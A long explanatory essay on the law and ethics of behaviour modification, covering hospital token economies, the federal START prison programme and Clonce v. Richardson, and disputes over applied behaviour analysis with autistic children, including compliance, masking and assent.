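This programme was better than Patton's in most important ways. The goal was LM's own, she had agreed to the terms, and if she failed she would be no worse off than before. But the hospital had caused her lack of privacy by housing six women in a room with nothing to undress behind. The other five also had to go without curtains, and nobody had offered them an agreement. Keeping a dormitory bare so that privacy will motivate one patient deprives all the patients in it of privacy.

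It is also unclear how much *Wyatt* would have changed. The order guaranteed a curtain, not a private room, so the hospital could lawfully have offered LM the same deal. Even with a curtain, she might have wanted a private room badly enough to diet for it. The report covers a single patient with no comparison, so it cannot show whether the reward would have worked without the humiliation.

Wexler accepted that the law might need rethinking if therapists could prove that nothing milder worked, but he doubted that they could. He was most sceptical about prisoners, delinquents and people with alcoholism. Programmes designed for withdrawn, long-stay patients had spread to these groups with little thought. Even for long-stay patients, he cited George Fairweather's work as a counterexample. Fairweather combined behaviour modification with social psychology to return chronic patients to the community.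 His patients had food, beds, recreation and access to the grounds by right, and the only rewards were money and passes to leave the hospital. In Wexler's reading of the evidence, traditional token economies did no better than Fairweather's programme at getting patients out of hospital and keeping them out.

Fairweather's programme could be harsh. Patients belonged to groups that policed their members and recommended how much money and leave each should get. To build cohesion, staff sometimes promoted or demoted a whole group, so a patient could lose a pass for something another member had done. Wexler admitted that this was group punishment and that nobody could calculate whether it was worse than making patients buy their dinner. He suggested asking patients which they preferred.

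His claim about effectiveness is also somewhat dated. Paul and Lentz's 1977 results for token economies were better than any he could have cited. The evidence shows that some long-stay patients can leave hospital without having to earn their meals, but not that all can, and the eight women at Anna who responded to nothing might have been among the exceptions.

### Consent that a hungry patient can withdraw

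Paul Friedman, a lawyer at the Mental Health Law Project rather than a therapist, argued in *Legal Regulation of Applied Behavior Analysis in Mental Institutions and Prisons* (1975) that the conflict between rights and therapy might be less serious than therapists feared, because people can waive constitutional rights. A competent patient could choose to enter a programme in which meals had to be earned. For a patient who was not competent, the state might waive some rights if this served the patient's interest and nothing less intrusive would work.

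In *Reflections on the Legal Regulation of Behavior Modification in Institutional Settings*, published in the same volume, Wexler agreed with Friedman about much else but doubted that waivers would work, because the patients therapists most wanted to reach were apathetic and dependent. Such patients would probably not waive the right to a free bed for a demanding course of self-improvement.

Patients who did sign a waiver would be able to change their minds. In 1973 a federal appeals court ruled in *Knecht v. Gillman* that people who consent to aversive treatment with apomorphine, a drug that makes them vomit, must be able to withdraw at any time. If the same rule applies to a token economy, a hungry patient who has run out of tokens can easily revoke the waiver and eat. A patient who knows this in advance has little reason to earn tokens.

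Wexler wondered whether a patient should sometimes be able to waive the right to revoke as well. Someone who wants to change but doubts their own willpower might reasonably want to be held to a promise. But he worried that administrators would apply any exception too broadly, and he concluded that if patients could revoke freely, the waiver approach would probably fail in practice.

If such a programme stops working as soon as a patient can ask for dinner and get it, the patient was working to avoid going without. LM could have withdrawn and returned to the dormitory at any time, but she stayed in her programme because she wanted the room more than she minded the diet. A programme that rewards patients with extras rather than necessities can let them withdraw without difficulty.

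Setting a time limit on the deprivation does not help much. Suppose a hospital starts providing basics unconditionally to patients who have failed to earn them for three months. Wexler pointed out that once patients know the rule, some may fail on purpose and wait out the three months.

Wexler thought it would be hard to argue that losing a bare minimum was in the interest of a patient who could not make the decision. Johnson had described the standards as minimums, so courts may not be able to weigh them against the state's reasons for overriding them, as they usually do with rights.

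Some critics went further than either lawyer and said that nobody in an institution can consent freely, because everyone there wants to get out. Wexler rejected this. Courts treat plea bargains as voluntary even though defendants accept them to avoid prison, so the law must reserve "coercion" for unfair pressure. If the hope of release invalidated consent, confined patients could not validly consent to any therapy, even therapy they wanted. Punishing a patient for refusing, or withholding privileges in retaliation, would be unfair pressure. Friedman's proposed rules would let a hospital release a patient for having improved, but never make release depend on taking part in a programme.

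Goldiamond, the behaviour analyst who counted a learner's alternatives, looked for unfairness in how a reward gets its force. In *Singling Out Behavior Modification for Legal Regulation* (1975), he points out that experimenters often keep a pigeon at 70 per cent of its normal weight, so its apparent choice between working and resting may be a choice between survival and starvation. When an agency produces the deprivation and then offers relief in return for the behaviour it wants, he writes, "coercion is severe". This fits Patton's meals and the blended dinner better than it fits LM's case, since no one had set up her dormitory to motivate her.

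### Whether behaviour modification needed its own law

Friedman, Wexler and Goldiamond took part in an exchange in the *Arizona Law Review* about how far the law should go. Other contributors were more hostile to the whole field. The contents page, *Viewpoints on Behavioral Issues in Closed Institutions*, lists a commentary by Edward Opton that calls institutional behaviour modification "a fraud and sham".

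Friedman proposed a statute. A review committee of two behaviour analysts from different schools and a physician would judge whether a procedure worked and was professionally sound. A human rights committee of five outsiders, including a lawyer and someone representing patients, would sort procedures by how intrusive they were:

- Rewards other than basics, used for the patient's own benefit, would need approval once and could then be used freely.
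- Milder penalties, such as a brief time-out for a tantrum, would need initial approval, and staff would report each use to both committees within seven days.
- Everything else would need approval case by case, with the patient's informed consent or, for someone unable to give it, a guardian's consent and a finding that nothing milder would do.

Friedman's examples of the most intrusive procedures include making a severely disabled child's meals depend on learning to speak. So his statute would have required far more paperwork than *Wyatt*, but it could have permitted this practice, which *Wyatt* appears to rule out.

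Goldiamond objected to regulating only one school of therapy. Every psychiatric hospital gives patients more privileges as they improve. If a behaviour analyst does this with tokens and a psychiatrist does it informally, the patient faces the same rule, but only the analyst would need a committee's approval. Hospitals would avoid the procedures that required forms. He also thought that requiring published evidence before a treatment could be used would stop anyone from producing that evidence. Under such a requirement, a committee in 1965 would have had to reject token economies and almost every other behavioural treatment.

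Goldiamond's main example was a girl who banged her head so persistently that staff had put her in a football helmet and tied her hands. After rewards failed, therapists slapped her cheek and said "don't" each time she banged her head. After fewer than a dozen slaps, the word alone was enough to stop her, and she began to socialise. Her parents withdrew her when they learned about the slaps, and before long she was in restraints again, with her face bruised and her hair torn out. Goldiamond argued that Friedman's statute would have required approval for the slaps but not for the restraints.

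That is a good objection to Friedman's draft, but Johnson had already dealt with it in *Wyatt* for the hospitals the case covered. Outside emergencies, he allowed restraint only on a professional's written order, which expired after 24 hours, and he required staff to check the patient every hour. The slaps would probably have needed consent under his standard on aversive conditioning. He could regulate both restraint and slaps because he started from what patients were owed, whatever the therapist's theory. Goldiamond himself noted that the *Wyatt* committees reviewed all rehabilitation programmes. He would have accepted rules that covered every kind of treatment, or a requirement that every institution disclose its assessments, methods and results.

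### What later law kept

Governor George Wallace and the Alabama Mental Health Board appealed, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit largely upheld Johnson's ruling in *Wyatt v. Aderholt* (1974). The court also relied on that decision that year to reverse a ruling against patients in Georgia, extending the right to treatment beyond Alabama.

Also in 1974, a federal judge in Texas applied similar reasoning to young offenders in *Morales v. Turman*. He found a right to treatment in the state's juvenile institutions and condemned practices such as making boys pull up grass without bending their knees. The case was appealed, and by 1977 the Fifth Circuit had expressed doubt about whether juveniles had such a right.

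The Supreme Court recognised a narrower set of rights in *Youngberg v. Romeo* (1982), a case about a man with a profound intellectual disability who was injured dozens of times in a Pennsylvania institution. Pennsylvania conceded that it owed him adequate food, shelter, clothing and medical care. The Court added reasonable safety, freedom from unreasonable restraint, and the minimum training needed to secure these. It also told judges to presume that a qualified professional's decision is valid unless it departs substantially from accepted practice. Patients can therefore still claim food and shelter under the Constitution, but a locker or a curtain is harder to claim than it was in Johnson's court. A patient challenging a reward programme also has to overcome the presumption that the professional's decision was valid.

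Professional judgment had also been changing, however. Ayllon, who had once charged patients to enter the dining room, acknowledges in *Behavior Modification in Institutional Settings* (1975) that the law forbids taking away food, privacy and certain basic rights, and he cites *Wyatt*. Athabasca University now teaches students, on its page *Token Economies*, that nutritious meals, a comfortable environment and reasonable freedom of movement cannot be taken away and used in a token economy.

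Regulations provide the most detailed protection today, much as Wexler predicted statutes would. Federal rules cover residential facilities that take Medicaid money to care for people with intellectual disabilities. These facilities must give residents privacy and let them keep their own clothes and possessions. They may not compel residents to work for them and must pay those who do. Programmes for managing behaviour need written consent from the resident or a guardian, and approval from a committee that includes people with no financial stake in the facility. The rules do not cover psychiatric hospitals in general.

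They still allow food as a reward if staff consider the resident's nutritional needs. But every resident must get at least three meals a day, with appropriate utensils and in a form that suits their level of development. That would make it hard to justify Patton's single large spoon, or a blended dinner for someone who can chew.

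## The START programme in a federal prison and Clonce v. Richardson

In 1974, Wexler knew of only one lawsuit over a reward programme. It concerned START (Special Treatment and Rehabilitative Training), which the US Bureau of Prisons ran from September 1972 to March 1974 at its Medical Center for Federal Prisoners in Springfield, Missouri. START took men from the segregation units of other federal prisons, where staff had isolated them for repeated violence or rule-breaking. Although the programme ran in a prison hospital, its criteria excluded anyone overtly psychotic.

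Many of the men in START were dangerous. Norman Carlson, director of the Bureau of Prisons, described them at a House Judiciary Committee hearing, published as *Behavior Modification Programs in the Federal Bureau of Prisons* (1974). The 19 participants averaged 21 disciplinary reports each, and 11 had received new sentences for crimes in prison, six of them for murder. START was supposed to get these men out of segregation, which Carlson called one of the most harmful things prisons do.

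In *Clonce v. Richardson* (1974), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri said that START aimed to make the men fit for the general population of an ordinary prison, not for life outside. The Justice Department later defended this as a first step, because men in segregation could not join the programmes that prepared prisoners for release. That is fair, but the immediate benefit still went to the prisons.

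### Starting with a Bible and a newspaper

A new arrival spent at least a week at an orientation level and then worked up through eight numbered levels. Each day staff rated him "acceptable" or "unacceptable" in twelve areas, from hygiene to work, to decide whether he had earned a "good day". According to *Behavior Modification Programs*, a 1975 report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, level I took 20 good days, level II took 25, and each of the next five took 30. By level VII, 20 of the 30 had to be consecutive. A man who never had a bad day would need more than six months, and staff expected eight or nine. A flagrant rule violation sent a prisoner back down.

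Prisoners who reached higher levels got more showers and more time out of their cells, and their monthly spending limit in the prison shop rose from $5 to $35. The largest reward came at the end, when staff recommended restoring all the "good time" (days off a sentence) that a prisoner had lost through misconduct.

At the orientation level, a prisoner had:

- a hometown newspaper and a Bible, but no educational or political reading, which ruled out *Ebony*, *Jet*, a Muslim newspaper, books on Chicano rights and Marxist writings
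- no television, radio or prison shop
- two showers and two hours of exercise a week
- no free association with other Muslims in the unit, if he was Muslim
- no chance of regaining lost good time

Some restrictions applied at every level. Prisoners could not leave the unit for worship. Catholic and Protestant chaplains would hold individual services on request, but Muslims had no access to their own spiritual leaders. Staff continually watched and listened to the men to measure their progress. Wexler suggested that the prisoners might also have asked in court whether the Bureau tended to select politically outspoken men.

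Unlike Patton State Hospital, START did not make people earn their meals or beds. Its prisoners ate food from the same kitchen as everyone else at the Medical Center and could have visitors on the same terms as the general population.

The Bureau did not tell men that it was considering them for START, and gave them no hearing and no way to object. A man could refuse to take part once he arrived, but he then stayed at the orientation level, usually for a year, before staff recommended his removal. GAO met one prisoner who had refused, and who left his cell for two hours of recreation a week and for a few minutes at mealtimes to collect his food. A man who agreed to take part after a week of this had consented in a sense, but his alternative was usually a year in these conditions.

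START's staff said the orientation level differed little from the segregation units the men had come from. If so, most of the rewards above it were offers, at least by the statistical baseline. Judge John Oliver compared the two and disagreed. Prisoners in ordinary segregation could read books that circulated among the cells, most could attend religious services, and they could return to the general population without first completing a programme. START had taken these things away so that it could offer them back as rewards. Television was different because segregation units did not provide it either.

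### The Catch-22

The prisoners complained in court about the privileges they had lost. The government replied that START had to reduce their privileges first because it would otherwise have had no incentives to offer. Its lawyers added that "if Petitioners complain of their loss, then these privileges must be incentives".

Wexler granted that this made some psychological sense, but he called it a legal Catch-22. A prisoner who complains about losing a right shows that the right is a good reward, which gives the prison a reason to withhold it.

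By this reasoning, the more badly people need something, the stronger the case for taking it away. The same reasoning would have justified selling meals at Patton, where patients protested outside the dining room. But how much people want something does not determine whether they have a right to it.

A prisoner can badly want his books back and still refuse to cooperate to get them, so the psychological argument is also weaker than it looks. GAO's list of the men in START includes four non-participants. The lost privileges did not work as incentives for them, though their complaints may have been sincere.

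### Three experts who disagreed

The prisoners' lawyers and the Bureau jointly chose three experts to inspect START and interview staff and prisoners. All three had worked in behaviour modification. Nathan Azrin had co-designed the token economy at Anna State Hospital, Harold Cohen had worked on a reward programme for young offenders in Washington, D.C., and William DeRisi had studied another in California.

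One expert was generally favourable to START's techniques and results, and another was generally unfavourable. The third liked the design of such programmes but firmly believed that all of them should be voluntary. Oliver did not say in his opinion which expert held which view, so we can't tell from it which was Azrin's. Still, the opinion shows that criticism came from inside the field as well as from civil liberties lawyers.

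The lawyers never cross-examined the experts. In February 1974, while both sides were still submitting arguments, Carlson told the court that the Bureau would close START because too few prisoners qualified and it cost too much. GAO later estimated the cost at about $46 per prisoner per day, compared with $21 for the Medical Center as a whole.

The Bureau then asked Oliver to dismiss the case, while the prisoners wanted him to decide all of it. He let part of it continue, because courts can still rule on a practice that has ended if it is likely to recur and to escape review each time. He relied on Carlson's testimony to Congress that the Bureau would go on using behaviour modification with rewards "whenever appropriate".

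### A right to a hearing, and nothing more

On 31 July 1974, Oliver ruled that forcing prisoners into START without a hearing had violated their right to due process. He also declared that the Bureau would violate the Fifth Amendment if it did the same with a future programme modelled on START. Prisoners had to receive at least the kind of hearing that the Supreme Court had required five weeks earlier in *Wolff v. McDonnell*, a case about prison discipline.

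The Bureau had argued that the men were already in segregation, so the transfer had deprived them of nothing that required a hearing. It also described START as treatment. Oliver held that the label was irrelevant and that the test was whether the transfer brought a major change in the conditions of confinement. He found that it did, since the men lost reading and worship, were constantly monitored, and had to complete a programme to regain ordinary privileges.

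Oliver dismissed the remaining questions as moot because START's closure had left nothing for the court to resolve. These included whether prisoners had a right to withdraw at any time without penalty, and whether START violated their rights to religion, speech, association and privacy, subjected them to unreasonable searches, or was cruel and unusual punishment. The court therefore never decided whether the method itself was lawful, though Oliver remarked that a prisoner "may not have a constitutional right to prevent such experimentation".

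A hearing is still worth having because it gives a prisoner a chance to correct mistakes. The Bureau's disciplinary rules, revised that October to comply with *Wolff*, covered his right to answer charges, call witnesses, present documents and have a staff member represent him. Of the 23 men the Bureau sent to START, staff later removed two as psychotic, and therefore ineligible, and three as unsuitable. One of the psychotic prisoners had been there for six months. A hearing might have caught some of these errors before the men were transferred.

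But a hearing does little for a man who meets the criteria. He can have a fair hearing, lose, and still be put in a cell with a Bible and a newspaper. *Clonce* required a prison to follow certain steps before changing a prisoner's conditions, but it did not set minimum conditions, as *Wyatt* had for a hospital.

### Seven successes, or ten, or one

By the court's count, the Bureau considered 99 men and found 26 suitable. Nineteen took part, and seven completed the programme. GAO's figure of 23 participants includes four men whom the Bureau later decided had not met the criteria. Carlson claimed ten successes, which according to GAO included three men who had not finished but had reached the upper levels when START closed.

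Robert Kastenmeier chaired the House subcommittee, whose members had visited Springfield in October 1973, gone through the files and found only one clear success. He objected that START was involuntary and that it began with isolation, which can damage people. Martin Groder, a psychiatrist who was planning a new federal research prison at Butner, North Carolina, agreed that some people deteriorate in long segregation.

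START's former manager followed up the ten men in August 1974. Six had adjusted acceptably and four were back in long-term segregation, two of them after managing for six months. This may be a respectable result for men who had failed at almost everything else. Carlson pointed out that most of the men whom prisons had referred but the Bureau had rejected were still in segregation. However, the Bureau had rejected them as unsuitable, so they are a poor comparison group. GAO concluded that START's accomplishments were unclear, and that definite goals and a proper control group would have made them easier to judge.

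GAO also found that START held some men for extended periods after they had met its requirements for leaving, because wardens at other prisons could refuse to take them, and some did. START taught men to expect rewards for good behaviour, but it was failing to give these men the transfer it had promised for finishing.

The Bureau planned to run Butner's research programmes differently. Groder told the subcommittee that prisoners would go there only if they signed a written agreement, would lose nothing by refusing, and could return to their old prison if they changed their minds. When Kastenmeier asked what a prisoner's consent was worth, Groder replied that it depended on whether one thought anything in prison could be voluntary, but that these men would have more control over their situation than anyone else in the federal system. The plan would have given prisoners much of the right to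 withdraw that Oliver had declined to rule on, but only as a policy, which the Bureau could change.

Meanwhile, the Bureau kept a long-term control unit at its prison in Marion, Illinois. Its official policy called for goals and increasing privileges, much like START's, but avoided the term "behavior modification". In practice, GAO found no system of levels at Marion and few goals. Staff expected men to behave for about a year, and some prisoners said they did not know what they had to do or how long they would stay. A court ordered the release of 32 men from the unit because 16 months there was out of proportion to their offence of joining a work stoppage. Closing the controversial START programme therefore did not remove the problem, which supports Oliver's view that the label should not matter and Goldiamond's complaint about regulating a single school of therapy.

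### The Alabama cellblock

*Applied Behavior Analysis and the Imprisoned Adult Felon* (Milan, Wood and colleagues, 1974) describes a token economy for adult prisoners that worked differently from START. Milan, Wood and colleagues ran it from November 1970 to February 1972 at Draper Correctional Center, a maximum-security state prison in Alabama. Azrin and Cohen visited early on and helped shape it.

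Prisoners earned points for getting up on time, making their beds, cleaning the space around them, looking neat, doing chores and studying. They could exchange 60 points for an hour in the television room, poolroom or lounge, 50 for a cup of coffee, and 450 for a packet of cigarettes. Meals, visits and medical care required no points, even for men whose accounts were overdrawn.

The Alabama project did charge one point a minute for time in the rest of the prison, where men could see friends, watch films and go to club meetings. A man who completed all four morning tasks earned 240 points, enough for four hours. Prisoners in other cellblocks presumably did not need points for this, so the project also made men earn some ordinary freedom.

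In another prison programme, the first 33 men had volunteered for a job-training project, and the researchers selected the other 23 at random from the prison population. Any of them could leave by requesting a transfer to another cellblock, which usually took three to five days and did not affect their release date. A man who did not want to take part in START could wait a year to leave.

The cellblock's correctional officer insisted he could get the men to do their morning tasks if the researchers let him. They gave him nine days to try his usual methods, then went back to encouragement before introducing points.

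| Condition, in order | Morning tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Encouragement and feedback only | 66% |
| The officer's threats, curses and extra work | 64% |
| Encouragement and feedback only | 69% |
| 60 points per task, whether or not the man did it | 82% in the first half, 67% in the second |
| 60 points per task, only if he did it | 79% in the first half, 93% in the second |
| 90 points per task, only if he did it | 90% |

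As with the tokens at Anna, the points worked because the men had to earn them. Free points raised performance only briefly, and that rise may have been due to the programme's novelty. Increasing the points awarded by half had no detectable effect, though there was little room left for improvement. When Milan and colleagues later made the points free again, performance fell to 78 per cent, and it recovered to 94 per cent once the men had to earn them.

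The comparison with threats is limited because the officer could not write disciplinary reports and did not carry out some of his threats. The experiment shows that shouting at prisoners did not get them to make their beds, but not how they would have responded to a punishment they expected to receive.

Some of the gains also lasted after the programme and its points ended. In the following weeks, the men completed 81 per cent of the tasks, more than before the programme began. The figure fell from 86 per cent in the first half of that period to 77 per cent in the second, although this drop could have been due to chance.

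Most of the men at Draper were young and serving a first or second sentence, usually for a property crime. They were rewarded for tasks like making a bed, which is much easier than giving up violence. Their results therefore cannot show that START's prisoners would have changed for rewards like coffee and an hour of pool. But the results count against the government's claim that a prison must first take away prisoners' privileges to have anything to reward them with. Draper's prisoners responded to rewards while keeping their meals and visits, and they could leave the programme within a week.

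## Applied behaviour analysis with autistic people and the dispute over compliance

Applied behaviour analysis (ABA) is the profession that uses operant conditioning to change behaviour in clinics, schools and homes. Many of its clients are young children with autism, a lifelong developmental condition that affects how people communicate, relate to others and respond to sensations. The men at Draper could leave their cellblock by asking for a transfer, but a four-year-old can't choose to leave therapy because the parents decide. ABA grew out of the same research as the hospital token economies, and its usual rewards are mild, such as praise, a snack or a turn with a toy. But many people who went through it as children have since written about it, and some describe it as traumatic.

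### What happens in a session

The best-known format is discrete trial teaching, which breaks a skill into small steps and drills each one. Suppose a therapist wants to teach a four-year-old boy who barely speaks to recognise objects by name. She puts out several toys, sees that he reaches for a train, and uses the train as that day's reward. Each trial then goes roughly like this:

1. She puts a cup and a shoe on the table and says "Give me the cup."
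2. If he does nothing, she prompts him by pointing at the cup or guiding his hand to it.
3. If he hands her the cup, she praises him at once and lets him have the train for half a minute.
4. If he picks the shoe, he gets no train, and she helps him more on the next attempt.
5. She writes down the result, pauses briefly and starts again.

Over many trials she prompts him less, until he responds to the words alone. She may also use a token economy, in which he exchanges five stickers on a board for the train.

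Other formats look more like play. In pivotal response training, the boy might reach for the train, and the therapist would hold on to it until he made some attempt at the word. Leaf, Cihon and colleagues (2021), in *Concerns About ABA-Based Intervention*, complain that critics often treat discrete trials as the whole of ABA.

The train only works as a reward if the boy doesn't already have it, so therapists often ask parents to put a favourite toy away between sessions. The boy loses nothing by refusing to work for a train the therapist brought, but if his parents have put his own train on a high shelf, he is working to get it back.

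If an autistic boy cries during a task and the therapist ends it, he may learn that crying ends tasks. Some therapists therefore keep the demand in place until he complies, a procedure called escape extinction. This makes sense as conditioning, but crying may be his only way of saying no.

### Lovaas's 1987 study

Much of ABA's reputation comes from Ivar Lovaas, a psychologist who ran the Young Autism Project at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). In 1987 he reported on 19 autistic children who had started treatment before the age of four and received an average of 40 hours a week of one-to-one therapy for at least two years. A comparison group of 19 children received ten hours a week or less. According to *Differential Predictors of Response to Early Start Denver Model*, a different research group had studied the 21 children in a second comparison group.

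Nine of the 19 children in the intensive group (47 per cent) completed first grade in an ordinary class and had IQ scores in the normal range, as did one of the 40 comparison children. This was an extraordinary result at a time when many people expected autistic children to spend their lives in institutions.

The study's design limits what its result can show. Lovaas did not assign children at random, and a child's group depended on whether enough therapists were available. A place in an ordinary class also depends partly on how hard parents push and what a school will accept. *Anti-ableism and scientific accuracy in autism research* points out that the finding has not been replicated. The closest attempt may be a 2005 study by Glen Sallows and Tamlynn Graupner, in which 48 per cent of the children learned rapidly and did well in ordinary classrooms. But both of its groups received intensive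 ABA, so it can't show how the children would have done without it.

Lovaas also used physical punishment. According to Leaf and colleagues, two of whom worked with him, he used electric shock at UCLA in the 1960s, replaced it with spanking by the early 1970s, and stopped spanking by the end of the decade. They say the project aimed for at least 100 rewards for every punishment. The 1987 paper describes a loud "no" or a slap on the thigh. Lovaas reported that these had mattered in tests with individual children and doubted that anyone could reproduce his results without them.

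It is awkward for ABA's present-day defenders to keep citing the study while rejecting its use of aversives. Leaf and colleagues reply that researchers have since changed many of the same behaviours without aversives. They may well be right, but then the evidence for modern ABA has to come mainly from that later research.

They also say that Lovaas used shock only for life-threatening self-injury, not for repetitive behaviour, but his own early work contradicts this. In 1965 Lovaas, Benson Schaeffer and James Simmons described experiments in which five-year-old twins learned to approach adults to escape or avoid painful shocks. This was negative reinforcement, because relief from pain rewarded the twins for seeking company. The twins became more affectionate towards adults after they had come to associate them with the shocks stopping. The experimenters also used shock to suppress the twins'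 tantrums and self-stimulation.

### How much it helps, and how little anyone knows about harm

Reviews of intensive programmes for young children generally find benefits, though smaller and less certain ones than Lovaas reported. *What do Cochrane systematic reviews say about interventions for autism spectrum disorders?* summarises an older review of five studies with 203 children. Treated children outscored those who received the usual services by about 0.75 standard deviations in IQ, 0.69 in adaptive behaviour (everyday skills such as dressing and communicating) and 0.5 in expressive language. Only one study was randomised, and the reviewers cautioned that most of the data came from the others.

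A 2023 meta-analysis, *Comprehensive ABA-based interventions in the treatment of children with autism spectrum disorder*, pooled 11 studies, one of them randomised, with 632 participants in total. It found moderate advantages for ABA in intellectual functioning and adaptive behaviour, but no clear advantage in language or in the severity of autistic symptoms. In eight of the studies, the comparison children received a mixture of the usual services, which could include some ABA, and none of the studies measured how much. The results may therefore understate the effect of ABA compared with no treatment. The lack of randomisation in the other ten studies could bias the results in either direction.

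These studies mostly measured whether children gained skills, and few checked for harm. Kristen Bottema-Beutel and colleagues reported in 2021 that fewer than a tenth of 150 studies of interventions for young autistic children mentioned adverse events. The lack of reported harm is therefore weak evidence that the interventions are safe.

Leaf and colleagues defend ABA by arguing that no data link any number of hours with harmful results, and that 40 hours a week is close to the 30 to 35 that children spend at school. But the lack of data is weak evidence of safety if researchers seldom collected any. The comparison with school is also weak, since a pupil in a class of 25 can daydream, and many of the children receiving ABA are too young for school.

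Critics have tried to fill the gap with surveys. The most disputed is by Henny Kupferstein, who surveyed 460 autistic adults and caregivers online in 2018. Among respondents with ABA experience, 46 per cent met the survey's threshold for post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with 28 per cent of the others. In a rebuttal published the same year, Justin Leaf and three colleagues objected that the recruitment could have attracted people already hostile to ABA, that some questions were leading, and that nobody had checked the diagnoses or what treatment each person had received. Caregivers also had to report symptoms on behalf of children.

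These objections make 46 per cent an unreliable estimate of the rate of trauma among people who had ABA, but they do not show that the true rate is low. A better study would follow children from before treatment and have them assessed years later by clinicians who don't know which of them received ABA.

Interviews cannot establish how common these outcomes are either, but they can show the kinds of benefit and harm people experience. *Neurodiversity-Affirming Applied Behavior Analysis* describes a study in which autistic adults credited ABA with lasting benefits, including communication, which one of them called the "gift of speech". The same group also reported lasting damage to their mental health and their sense of control over their own bodies. Some felt that therapy had replaced their schooling.

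### Compliance as a target behaviour

Critics object mainly to what ABA teaches children about obeying. To teach other skills, a therapist needs a child who sits down, looks at the materials and follows instructions, so programmes often train those behaviours early. Compliance is the easiest behaviour to justify as a basis for everything else, but it also makes the therapist's work easier. Similarly, the tokens at Anna State Hospital worked best on the jobs that the ward needed done.

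*Affirming Neurodiversity within Applied Behavior Analysis* quotes Sparrow, an autistic writer who recalls being pushed to tears in therapy as a child and writes that "the only way to get the repeated torment to end was to comply". This accurately describes negative reinforcement from the learner's side. If a therapist stops pressing as soon as the child gives in, the child gives in more often, whatever the therapy was supposed to teach.

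Some critics worry that autistic children taught to comply through ABA will also give in to people who mean them harm. A child who has learned over thousands of trials that protest achieves nothing, and that adults can move their hands for them, may be less likely to resist an abuser. This is plausible, and autistic people have good reason to fear abuse. But nobody seems to have compared rates of abuse between people who had ABA and similar people who did not, so the size of the effect is unknown.

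Defenders answer that some compliance protects children, such as stopping at the kerb when a parent shouts "stop". Leaf and colleagues begin with an early case that Montrose Wolf and colleagues reported in 1964. An autistic boy risked permanent loss of vision because he would not wear his glasses, and it is hard to argue that the therapists should have respected his refusal. After treatment he wore them, his tantrums ended, and his mother called him "a new source of joy".

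When sweets and fruit proved too weak as rewards for wearing the glasses, the team used the boy's meals. He had a right to his breakfast, so this method resembles the practice at Patton State Hospital more than most ABA today does, although its goal was to protect his eyesight. A good goal and a real emergency may excuse a method that would be wrong for teaching him to sit still.

### Hand-flapping and masking

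Many autistic people rock, flap their hands or repeat sounds, which they call stimming. They often describe it as a way to calm themselves or cope with too much noise and light. ABA programmes have commonly tried to reduce it. *The Social Validity of Behavioral Interventions* gives the example of therapists encouraging "quiet hands", which many autistic adults see as suppressing something harmless because other people find it odd. They argue that this trains people to mask, or hide their autistic traits to fit in.

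*Anti-ableism and scientific accuracy in autism research* says that ABA for autistic children derived from attempts to stop children behaving in ways thought wrong for their sex. Lovaas took part in such attempts in the 1970s, using similar methods, but he had begun his experiments with autistic children in the 1960s. If either grew out of the other, the work with autistic children came first. The connection still matters because it shows that a technique can be equally effective at producing a change nobody should have wanted.

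Leaf and colleagues respond that the claim of masking is hard to support because outcome studies used standardised measures, such as IQ scores and school placement. But these measures do not rule out masking. An IQ test does not measure how much effort a child spends on keeping still, and a child who masks well would also do well in an ordinary classroom. They argue more convincingly that new skills in language, play and self-care give people more options.

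The disagreement is narrower over particular behaviours. Head-banging injures the person who does it, but hand-flapping usually doesn't. A child who flaps all day may still have less time for other things. A therapist could ask what the child would lose if the behaviour stopped, and whether it would still need to stop if nobody else minded it.

### Affection and favourite things as rewards

Daniel Wilkenfeld and Allison McCarthy made the best-known philosophical case against ABA in a 2020 article in the *Kennedy Institute of Ethics Journal*. They argue that a dominant form of ABA breaches the principles of justice and of avoiding harm, and above all that it infringes children's autonomy. It can also infringe parents' autonomy when professionals push it on them aggressively. Even a three-year-old has preferences and interests from which an adult's values will grow. On this view, a therapist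 who reshapes them to make the child more like other children also interferes with the autonomy of the adult that child will become.

The choice of reward can make this worse. Many autistic children have one consuming interest, such as trains or maps, and it is often the strongest reward a therapist can find. Using it makes access to what the child loves most depend on doing what someone else wants. *Social Validity of Pivotal Response Treatment for Young Autistic Children* reports that some autistic people find being kept from a preferred activity extremely aversive, although a therapist might record the same session as entirely positive reinforcement. Wexler had made much the same complaint about the hospital programmes.

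Affection is harder to judge. Parents are usually more delighted by a first word than by a thrown plate, and no sensible moral baseline requires them to react equally to both. But a child has a right to basic warmth whatever happens, including comfort when frightened. If a therapist is friendly throughout and beams at a correct answer, the extra delight is an offer. She is withholding warmth the child is owed if she goes expressionless until the child does what she wants, or asks parents to ignore a distressed child so that their attention stays effective as a reward.

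The usual advice to ignore tantrums may be harmless when a child is shouting for a second biscuit, but it would be a serious mistake when a child is screaming because the lights hurt. The two can look alike, which is a good reason to find out what causes a behaviour before removing attention from it.

### What a therapist does when a child says no

In recent years, many behaviour analysts have responded to such criticism by giving more weight to assent, meaning whether the child is willing to continue once a parent's consent has allowed therapy to begin. A child can show this without speaking.

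*Before the Potty Party* describes several ways a therapist can seek a child's assent to toilet training. The therapist can ask, watch whether the child walks into the bathroom willingly, let the child choose a happy or sad face to stick on a picture of the bathroom, or let the child try one part of the routine first. A child who puts up the sad face, turns away or starts to cry has withdrawn assent.

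The therapist then stops asking for the task and tries to find out what was wrong with it. *Ableism in Applied Behavior Analysis* suggests changing the materials, timing or order of the tasks. In the earlier session, the therapist might put the cup away, give the boy a break, and later try the same lesson with his toy trains. She might also teach him a sign for "stop" and stop whenever he uses it. This reverses escape extinction, because refusing now gets him out of the task.

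A child who is allowed to refuse might refuse everything and learn nothing. The paper accepts that lost teaching time is a real drawback. It also lets a therapist override a refusal for an overwhelmingly compelling reason, such as safety. A child may have to hold an adult's hand beside a busy road or sit through a painful medical procedure. This exception needs monitoring, because a therapist who is convinced that a lesson matters for a child's whole future could use it to justify overriding nearly any refusal.

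What the child can do after refusing also matters. Suppose the boy may leave the table whenever he likes, but his train stays with the therapist. If he comes back, he may be assenting to the session, or he may only want the train. If he can leave and play with the train elsewhere, his return is much better evidence of whether he likes the sessions. Goldiamond's method of counting the ways to obtain an important reward applies here, because a boy with only one way to get his train has no real alternative.

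It is unclear how often therapists work like this. *Neurodiversity-Affirming Applied Behavior Analysis* reports that, of 187 studies with assent procedures, only 28 described them in detail. Researchers who write "the child gave assent" may have watched closely for signs of distress throughout or only asked once at the start.

### From the Sunland scandal to a professional code

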